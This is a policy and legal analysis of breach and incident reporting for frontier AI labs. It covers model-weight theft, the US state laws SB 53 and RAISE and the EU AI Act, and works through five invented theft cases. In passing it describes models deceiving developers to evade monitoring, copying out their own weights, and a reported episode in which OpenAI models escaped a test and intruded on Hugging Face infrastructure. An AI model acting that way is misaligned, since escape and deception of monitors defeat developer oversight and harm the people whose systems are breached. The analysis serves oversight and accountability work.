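# Breach and incident reporting as a test of AI lab security

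## What is a breach report, and what claims could it test?

A breach report is a notice in which an organisation tells a public authority that someone has accessed its computer systems or data without permission. Companies that lose their customers' personal data have had to file such notices for years. Since January 2026 California has also required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report certain safety incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. Frontier developers also publish statements about how they protect their models from theft. Outsiders can rarely check those statements, so an actual intrusion, if it becomes public, may be the best evidence they get of whether the statements are accurate.

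A thief would most want the model's weights. A model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. California's SB 53 defines a model weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which is enormously expensive. Copying the weights costs far less, and anyone with the copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model.

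Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the usual reason for worrying about stolen model weights, which is that someone who holds them may be able to remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model or deployed around it. A company that runs its own model can refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, watch for users who keep asking, and close their accounts. A thief running a stolen copy avoids the monitoring and account controls, and can train the refusals away. Google DeepMind also worries that a thief could use a model that is good enough to speed up AI research to build a stronger one.

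Theft of weights is also hard to notice, because the owner still has the file and nothing stops working. It is permanent, because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

Developers have a decent reason not to publish detailed accounts of their defences, since these would help attackers. Anthropic says it cut passages from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, get the uncut version. SB 53 permits such redactions in the documents it requires, as long as the developer describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. Outsiders can therefore read that several people must approve access to the weights, but not how many systems the rule covers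 or how often staff get exceptions.

### What the developers say

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve developers and lists measures to keep unauthorized people away from model weights among the common elements. Anthropic's early statement *Frontier Model Security* suggested that many such measures could start as voluntary arrangements and that governments might later make them compulsory. SB 53 goes part of the way toward compulsory measures by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, and to comply with it. The law does not set the level of security, so what each company must do depends almost entirely on the wording it chooses.

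OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published under SB 53, describes unreleased weights as "protected through encryption (at rest and in transit), continuous monitoring" and access controls, including approval by more than one person and detailed logging. A theft of the weights would not by itself prove that any of these measures was missing. Weights have to be decrypted to run, so an intruder could take them from a machine in use even if OpenAI had encrypted every stored copy. To prove the description false, somebody would have to find out which control was missing. A theft would more directly test the framework's claim that "independent assessments validate effectiveness", because it would show that the controls were not effective against that thief, whatever the assessors concluded.

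OpenAI later promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It made the promise on 7 August 2026, after deciding that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. "Enhanced" compares the new protections with the old ones, and outsiders could see neither.

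Anthropic's Roadmap is closer to a claim about results. The company hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A breach is a good test of such a claim, but the word "most" makes this one compatible with many breaches.

The Roadmap builds on Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which the company first applied to a released model with Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a voluntary policy that the company has revised many times. Until May 2025, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded from its security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote so that the standard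 no longer had to stop any insider who was sophisticated or compromised by a state. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In the Roadmap, Anthropic still promises protections at least as rigorous as ASL-3 but does not list the attackers who fall outside "most", so a foreign intelligence service that had recruited an employee could probably steal the weights without contradicting the Roadmap.

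Google DeepMind's framework contains the boldest phrase, "we implement state-of-the-art security mitigations", but qualifies it heavily. It borrows a scale of security levels from RAND, a US research organisation, but adopts only the goals and principles behind each level, not the concrete measures RAND listed as benchmarks. For models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds some defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. Google DeepMind acknowledges that state actors might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but judges that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It may also accept a lower level if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. Testing that would require knowing how its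 rivals guard their weights, which is no easier to find out. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the higher bar for misuse risks but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

These documents also change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the older policy that accompanies the one quoted above (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A fair test has to use the version in force on the day of the intrusion, which may be months before anyone noticed it. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days.

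### From intrusion to evidence

An intrusion becomes evidence about a security claim only if somebody detects it, the law makes it reportable, the company files a report, and somebody outside the company learns enough to compare it with the claim. If any of these steps fails, the public sees nothing, just as it would if no intrusion had happened.

Whether an intrusion happens depends on attackers as well as defences. A badly guarded company that nobody attacks will have no breaches to report.

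Companies mostly have to detect breaches themselves. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, alarms raised by employees, feedback from users, and word from regulators or the press. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an episode from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which a few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the episode in April 2026 from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. By its own account, Anthropic is still working toward what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it has central records of all critical development work and AI systems search them for signs of theft or sabotage. Its Roadmap sets January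 2027 as the target.

The law also has to cover the event. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but unauthorized access to model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's amended law appears to have the same condition. The developer is the first to decide whether an event meets the definition. Under OpenAI's framework, staff triage an incident, investigate it, and analyse whether any law requires the company to report it.

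Developers must file within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The period starts in California when the developer discovers the incident, and in New York when the developer determines that one has occurred or has good reason to believe so, which means a company that takes a year to notice an intruder can still file on time.

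The last link is the weakest for anyone outside government, because both states exempt the filings from public disclosure and will publish only anonymized, aggregated summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A summary that counts two incidents without naming the companies cannot contradict any company's framework. In principle, officials who read the filings could use them to identify false statements. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Which ban applies depends on the document that contains the claim. Anthropic treats its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The sentence about "most attackers" is in the voluntary material, so officials would have to rely on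 SB 53's broader ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

A report is a filing to an authority, usually confidential, while a disclosure is a statement to the public. Either can exist without the other. Anthropic's published Risk Reports are disclosures, despite their name. Where no law requires a disclosure, the company decides what goes into it. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked for information about the company's security track record and noted that OpenAI had previously declined to share security incidents. A disclosure does not always make clear who else has been told. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, was still asking what the company had told any government body, affected party or the public.

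In an audit, a company invites people to examine or attack its controls before anyone has stolen anything, and agrees with them on what they may access. OpenAI's framework cites SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether a firm's controls worked over a period of time; certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security; and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. It doesn't give the findings of these assessments. Anthropic's policy allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

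A breach report arrives after the damage is done, whereas an audit can find a weakness in time to fix it. Still, an intrusion gives unusually unbiased evidence, because the company doesn't choose the intruder or limit how far he goes, as it does with the testers it hires. A theft can count heavily against a security claim, but a year without reports counts for little unless one knows how often intrusions end up being reported.

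### Five test cases

The laws differ enough in wording that it helps to apply each to the same five invented intrusions, described below. In each intrusion, the victim is a frontier developer large enough for the AI laws to apply, and the weights belong to one of its best models, which it has never released for download.

- Case A: a foreign intelligence service silently copies the weights. It demands nothing, publishes nothing, and runs the model only on its own machines. This is the theft that the developer is most likely to miss altogether. It would embarrass OpenAI's statement about continuous monitoring more than Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+, whose added defences are not aimed at states.

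- Case B: an employee takes the weights to a competitor. The employee had permission to work with them, so no outsider had to break in, and what gives the theft away may be a log entry or a rival's suspiciously good product. Whether it contradicts Anthropic's claim depends on whether "most attackers" includes a clever insider. Google DeepMind's framework names insiders among the threats that it means to address.

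- Case C: the weights appear online, where anyone can download them. Detection takes care of itself, and the public may know before the company does. What stays hidden is how they got out, and without that an outsider can see that the protection failed but not which part of it.

- Case D: somebody steals the weights, and later somebody uses them to injure people. Months may pass between the two, and the thief and the attacker need not be the same person. Investigators would have to connect the injuries to a model, and the model to the theft. Of the five cases, this is the only one in which anyone gets hurt.

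- Case E: an intruder reads the staff's internal forum but never reaches the weights. OpenAI's breach of 2023 is the nearest real event. Every claim about the weights survives it, strictly speaking. It still shows that somebody got past the outer defences, and a forum where engineers discuss their work may tell an intruder where to try next.

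## What must be reported in California and New York?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) both require frontier developers to report certain incidents involving their models to the state. Both laws cover theft of model weights, but a developer must report it only if it causes death or injury. New York rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's text closely, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

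### Who must report in California, and what

AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, reproduces SB 53 in full. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a lab with little revenue could hide an incident and face no penalty under SB 53.

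The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

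For the first kind, one injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. A theft that injures no one doesn't trigger this clause, even if the thief copies every model the company owns.

Some thefts might qualify in another way. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a model, including storing it, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. If a stolen model carried out a cyberattack on its own and hurt nobody, the developer would probably have to report it if the damage was $2 billion, but not if it was $900 million.

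The value of the weights is hard to count toward the billion dollars. When a spy copies the file, the model has not done any of those three things. If the model copied itself out, a lawyer could argue that it had evaded control and that the company had lost intangible property, which SB 53 counts as property. Another lawyer would answer that the company still has the original. Under SB 53, a fall in the company's share value is not a loss of property.

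Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm. A company may therefore have to report at once if its model tricks the monitoring system and copies its own weights to an outside server, but it doesn't have to if a foreign spy tricks the same system and copies the same weights.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in the part on whistleblowers also covers access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property. This broader definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, but it doesn't add to what the company must report.

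### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

The 15-day report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it can miss a dangerous theft in its early stages. If a company learns that terrorists have its weights but nobody has come to harm yet, the theft doesn't meet the definition and the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill became law, gives the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped to make a bioweapon, and says that the developer would have to notify law enforcement immediately.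 Under the law's wording, that is true only if the weapon has already hurt people or the case meets one of the other definitions. Otherwise, SB 53 would not require the company to report it, though keeping quiet would be reckless.

The reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. None of these items requires the developer to explain how an intruder got in, how long the intruder had access, or which protection failed. OpenAI could file a valid report about stolen weights without mentioning the encryption and monitoring it promises in its framework. The developer may amend the report as it learns more, but does not have to.

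Business groups complained to the Legislature that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but didn't get them. The complaint about the deadline seems weak because the form is so short, particularly since the company can amend its answers.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The Legislature exempted developers' reports from the public records law because publishing them could endanger public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The office and the Attorney General may share developers' reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

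The office's anonymized summaries to the Legislature and the Governor are due from 1 January 2027. A summary showing no incidents involving model weights in 2026 would not rule out several thefts that injured nobody.

A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. For the smallest company that could owe it, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The same maximum applies to a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and this may matter more for theft. If a developer promises in its framework that several people must approve access to the weights, and a thief gets in with one stolen password, the Attorney General could sue over the broken promise even though the theft was not reportable, but would first have to be told about the theft.

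### New York's version

S8828, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, repeals and replaces the original article. In the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), the clause on weights matches California's word for word, including the words "results in death or bodily injury". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert about the final law, lists the same injury condition. The other three kinds of incident also match California's, as do the thresholds for a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

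New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger stops a company from postponing its report by leaving its investigation open. It would have no effect if companies could choose the later of the two dates. California's law uses the word "discovers", which leaves more room to argue about when a suspicion became a discovery.

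For stolen weights, however, the reporting deadline starts only when the company reasonably believes that both a theft and an injury have occurred, because the definition requires both. A company with a complete recording of the theft would still have no deadline until it had reason to think that somebody had been hurt.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, they must file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts for officials. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will at least know who has a duty to report. A company that doesn't file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, can be fined $1,000 a day.

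New York's incident form requires the same four things as California's. The office can forward the reports to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Its annual report must include any changes to the law that it recommends. Morrison Foerster noted that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers can incur these penalties.

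California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" the protection of unreleased weights, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" this. If the office interprets New York's wording strictly, companies may have to publish claims specific enough that a breach could contradict them, although they can still redact details that would endanger their security.

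The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. It could conceivably use this power to ask about thefts of weights that have injured nobody. A developer might object that the legislature chose the injury condition deliberately and that an agency can't remove it by regulation. It isn't clear who would win. California's office has no comparable power. Each year California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it doesn't have to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

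### How the injury condition got in

Under earlier bills in both states, the theft of weights could be reportable before anyone was injured. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. The definition included theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape of the weights, if the event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms were mostly disasters with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

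SB 1047 would also have made a theft more informative, because the bill itself set a security standard, though a loose one. Developers would have needed reasonable protections, appropriate to the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers who can sustain a campaign). From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company mostly has to follow the framework it wrote itself.

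Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the parts of his veto message that the Assembly committee reprinted, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people used them, but he did not criticise the reporting of thefts. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", which fits poorly with the injury condition in the law he signed a year later.

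New York's original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), borrowed SB 1047's list of incidents involving model weights. A theft was a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. In June 2025 ASIS International, an association for security professionals, gave a malicious actor stealing a dangerous model as its example of what companies would have to disclose.

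The Legislature narrowed SB 53's wording in 2025. The Assembly committee listed the amendments made since it first approved the bill and introduced them as changes "[t]o address opposition concerns". One of them reduced certain kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". The committee did not name the kinds, but the clauses on model weights and on loss of control are the ones that now depend on death or injury. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, so the change must have been made on one of those dates. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the bar for catastrophic risk, which was more than 100 deaths in an earlier draft described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and is 50 in the final law.

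The committee didn't say who had objected to reporting thefts, or why. It reprinted much of a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. They complained about penalties, deadlines, trade secrets and the treatment of small developers, but not about the clause on weights. Anthropic's letter in support doesn't discuss that clause either. Anthropic welcomed the incident reports as part of a package that would hold its competitors to practices it already followed, and acknowledged that the bill was imperfect.

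So the case for the injury condition has to be inferred from more general complaints. The older test was vague, because a company would have had to decide within days whether an incident "demonstrably" raised the risk of a disaster, with a large fine if it decided wrongly. The old lists were also broad, and included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", although that too had to raise the risk of a disaster. The trade groups also worried about what would happen to sensitive filings once the state had them. They meant summaries of internal risk assessments, but a government record of thefts from AI companies would attract spies too.

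None of this supports waiting for an injury before requiring a report. Whether somebody copied the weights is a much clearer question than whether a stolen copy caused a particular death, so a legislature that wanted a clear rule could have required companies to report every confirmed theft. The worry about leaks is a reason to keep the reports short and guard them well, and SB 53 already requires very little in them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, in the San Francisco Public Press, quotes Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, calling exfiltration of weights "a huge, huge red flag for authorities and for the public". She said it leaves the whole model insecure, which is what leads to injuries. She thought California had left a loophole that New York's bill closed.

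Governor Kathy Hochul began negotiations over New York's bill by proposing to replace it with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators won back some provisions that go beyond California's, including the 72-hour deadline and the new office, but not the clause on weights. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul said she wanted changes because the bill as a whole imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The injury condition seems to have come in with the rest of California's text, without anyone arguing for it separately.

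The original New York clause may have been in force for a week. Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025, and it was to take effect on the ninetieth day afterwards, 19 March 2026. She signed the replacement on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* said that developers would have to describe how they "implement cybersecurity to prevent model theft". They will have to do so, but they won't have to report a failure of that cybersecurity if nobody gets hurt.

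### The five test cases

In **Case A**, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights. Neither state requires a report, even if the company catches the thief in the act. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required one if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster. That would have been hard to deny for a model that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks, since the service could remove the safeguards. For a less capable model, the company might have had a decent argument that it didn't need to report.

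**Case B (an employee takes the weights to a competitor).** Again, neither state requires a report. The employee's permission to work with the weights doesn't matter much, because carrying them off is exfiltration either way. The older bills covered "misappropriation", which describes this case well, but even at their broadest they might not have required a report, because they were aimed at dangerous thefts. A competitor that kept the safeguards and sold the model to ordinary customers would do the victim a great deal of commercial damage without making mass casualties more likely.

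**Case C (the weights appear online).** The injury condition is hardest to defend here. The company knows that its weights are out and cannot get them back, and anyone can remove the safeguards, yet it does not have to report to either state. The old wording fits much better because it included "inadvertent release" and "escape", so the company would not have needed to work out how the weights got out before reporting the leak.

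**Case D (someone uses stolen weights to injure people).** Both states require a report, and this is the only case of the five where New York's shorter deadline makes a difference. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the whole incident, while New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the company has good reason to believe that its stolen weights led to the injuries. If the attacker seems likely to attack again, the 24-hour rule also applies in both states.

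The company could still dispute that the theft "results in" the injuries, because months may have passed and a second criminal may have modified the model before using it. Neither law specifies how direct the connection must be. Under the original RAISE Act, harm caused by an intervening criminal counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the criminal's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better safeguards or security could reasonably have prevented that conduct. The replacement dropped this rule and provides only that large developers may still argue that someone else is responsible. Hochul's memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described another provision letting a developer explain the limits of its knowledge when reporting on a model that an unaffiliated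 third party had modified. S8828 doesn't contain that provision, but it doesn't stop a company from saying in its report what it doesn't know.

In **Case E**, an intruder reads the internal forum. Neither law requires a report, because the intruder never accessed the weights. The older bills probably wouldn't have required one either. They covered the "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls, but only with the same evidence of increased risk, and an intruder reading staff discussions would rarely provide that evidence.

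### Federal law

California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and a developer may then follow the federal rules instead. California could then stop receiving reports, since the federal rules don't have to require filing with the state. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy at the same time. A federal law with the same injury condition could qualify in both states, because each would compare the federal rules with its own.

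Federal law could also preempt, or override, the state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where that happens. Jones Walker noted that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can preempt one, and a company sued over a missing report can ask a court to find that federal law already does.

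## What must be reported in the European Union?

The European Union required developers of advanced AI to report incidents before California or New York did. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such a rule for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

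The EU's AI Act is binding, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with it. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by the harm they cause. The Code sets deadlines for those reports and lists the exfiltration of model weights among the events to report, without mentioning death or injury. But where the two conflict, the Act's definitions take priority. A company that discovers a theft of weights before it has harmed anyone therefore probably has no legal duty to report it, although not reporting it would be risky if the company has signed the Code.

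### What the Act requires

Article 55 applies to companies that supply general-purpose models "with systemic risk" in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) estimated that about 33 models met the threshold in July 2025. The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time.

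Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these companies to keep records of serious incidents and to report what they know about them, along with any possible fixes, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, and sometimes to national authorities. The Act gives these companies no deadline in days.

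Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) helps a little with property. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the significance of the damaged property and whether the damage is permanent both matter under the draft. But the draft covers a separate duty on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so it isn't direct guidance on Article 55.

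The EU definition is broader than the American ones in some respects. If criminals used a stolen model to wreck a factory's machines without hurting anyone, the damage might well count as serious harm to property, while in California it would have to exceed $1 billion. The EU definition is narrower on injuries, since harm to health must be serious, while California counts any bodily injury. The EU definition doesn't mention model weights.

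### The deadlines in the Code

Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which was finished in July 2025. The AI Office ran the process. Companies that sign the code ("signatories") promise to file an initial report within a set number of days if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" one of the events in this table.

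| Event in the Code | Initial report due within | Does Article 3(49) list it as a harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

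The reporting period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to start it. As in California and New York, slow detection doesn't make a report late. Only "exceptional circumstances" excuse a late report.

The Code defines exfiltration more broadly than ordinary usage does. Its definition covers access to the weights or "associated assets", as well as their transfer out of secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Unauthorised access to the weights might therefore count as exfiltration even if the intruder failed to move them out of secure storage.

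### Does a silent theft count?

Suppose a company discovers in March that somebody copied its weights in January, and it has no sign that anyone has used them. Whether it must tell the AI Office depends on whether the five-day item in the table creates a separate duty to report or only sets a deadline for incidents that already meet the Act's definition.

The argument against a duty to report rests on the words "leads to", because a theft that may lead to deaths later hasn't yet led to any. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) applied the list of harms in this way to a different event, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. Nobody had died, infrastructure kept running, and the damage to the wiki fell far short of serious harm to property, so he doubted that OpenAI had been required to file its report. By the same reasoning, a lab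 would not have to report that someone had silently copied its model weights.

The definition also refers to an incident "of an AI system", and EU law distinguishes a system from a model. The weights are the core of the model, which becomes part of a system when somebody builds a product around it, so the definition, taken literally, doesn't cover a break-in at a storage server. But Article 55 expressly requires companies that supply models to report serious incidents, and a court would be unlikely to accept a reading that makes that duty meaningless.

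The Code doesn't clearly fill the gap. Under its glossary, the Act's definition applies wherever the Code uses a term from Article 3, and "shall prevail in the event of any alternative and/or competing interpretation". "Serious incident" is one of those terms. On this reading, the table only determines how quickly a company must report something that already qualifies. The five-day deadline would still speed up the report of a breach that had led to a death or to serious property damage.

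The contrary reading relies on the structure of the Code's sentence about deadlines. On this reading, the breach itself triggers the report, just as a death does, and the text requires no further harm. The Code also calls for "purposive interpretation", meaning that readers should interpret the commitments in light of their aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. Elsewhere, it names model theft as a source of those risks. In its list of five-day events, act legal includes exfiltration without adding any condition, and Soder and Prović expect the Code to show how the Commission will interpret the Act.

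The requirement that the model's involvement led to the breach is awkward for this side too, because it describes a model that hacks its way out better than a file that a thief copies. Yet the glossary's reference to an "unauthorised actor" makes little sense unless the text was also meant to cover human thieves.

The narrow reading seems legally stronger, since a voluntary code can't widen a definition in legislation, especially when the code defers to that definition. The broad reading is probably closer to what the drafters wanted. A signatory that relied on the narrow reading would have to explain to the AI Office why it had disregarded the words "exfiltration of model weights", and most companies would presumably rather file the report.

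A lawyer could also argue that the theft is itself serious harm to property under the Act. Weights are very valuable and nobody can undo the copying, so the loss seems both significant and permanent. This argument faces the same difficulty as in California, because the company still has the original and it isn't obvious that losing exclusivity counts as harm to property under the Act.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the reporting duty did cover the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that it may miss important incidents in the future. The definition is much harder to apply when a person quietly copies weights, because no AI system has acted on somebody else's computers, as one did in the Hugging Face case.

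The Act may also not apply to the theft of a model that is still in training, because it excludes research, testing and development on models before companies put them on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported similar doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Code, by contrast, covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

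### Near misses

Even on the narrow reading, a signatory may have to tell the AI Office about a theft that has caused no harm, because it could count as a near miss. The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A theft of dangerous weights fits this definition fairly well, at least until somebody uses them.

Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but they can require a company to update its Model Report. Each signatory must give the AI Office this confidential document, which explains why the risks from a model are acceptable and how the company protects the model. The company must update the report if it has good reason to believe that events, of which the Code gives near misses as an example, have seriously undermined this explanation. It must then give the AI Office the new version within five business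 days of confirming it.

After a theft, a company would struggle to maintain an explanation that assumed nobody else had the weights. But it only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", so the AI Office might learn of the theft weeks or months after it would have received a five-day report.

### What the AI Office learns

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for serious incident reports, with fields that follow the Code. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, and what the company has done or thinks the authorities should do. If the company doesn't know something yet, it records that. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to act legal, the template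 should have a clear field showing which of these reports a company is filing.

The final report must include an analysis of root causes, covering "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The Code counts security measures as mitigations, so a company reporting a theft would have to explain which protections failed. California's form calls for a short and plain statement and doesn't require this explanation.

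The AI Office can then compare the explanation with what the company claimed beforehand. Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code's benchmark for such an outside group is about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with good hacking infrastructure but no prior access to the company. The Model Report must list the company's security measures and explain how they meet the goal.

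These claims are much easier to test than Anthropic's promise about "most attackers". If three amateurs stole the weights in a weekend, the company would struggle to argue that its defences met the goal. A theft by a foreign intelligence service would count against that argument only if the company had included such services in the goal.

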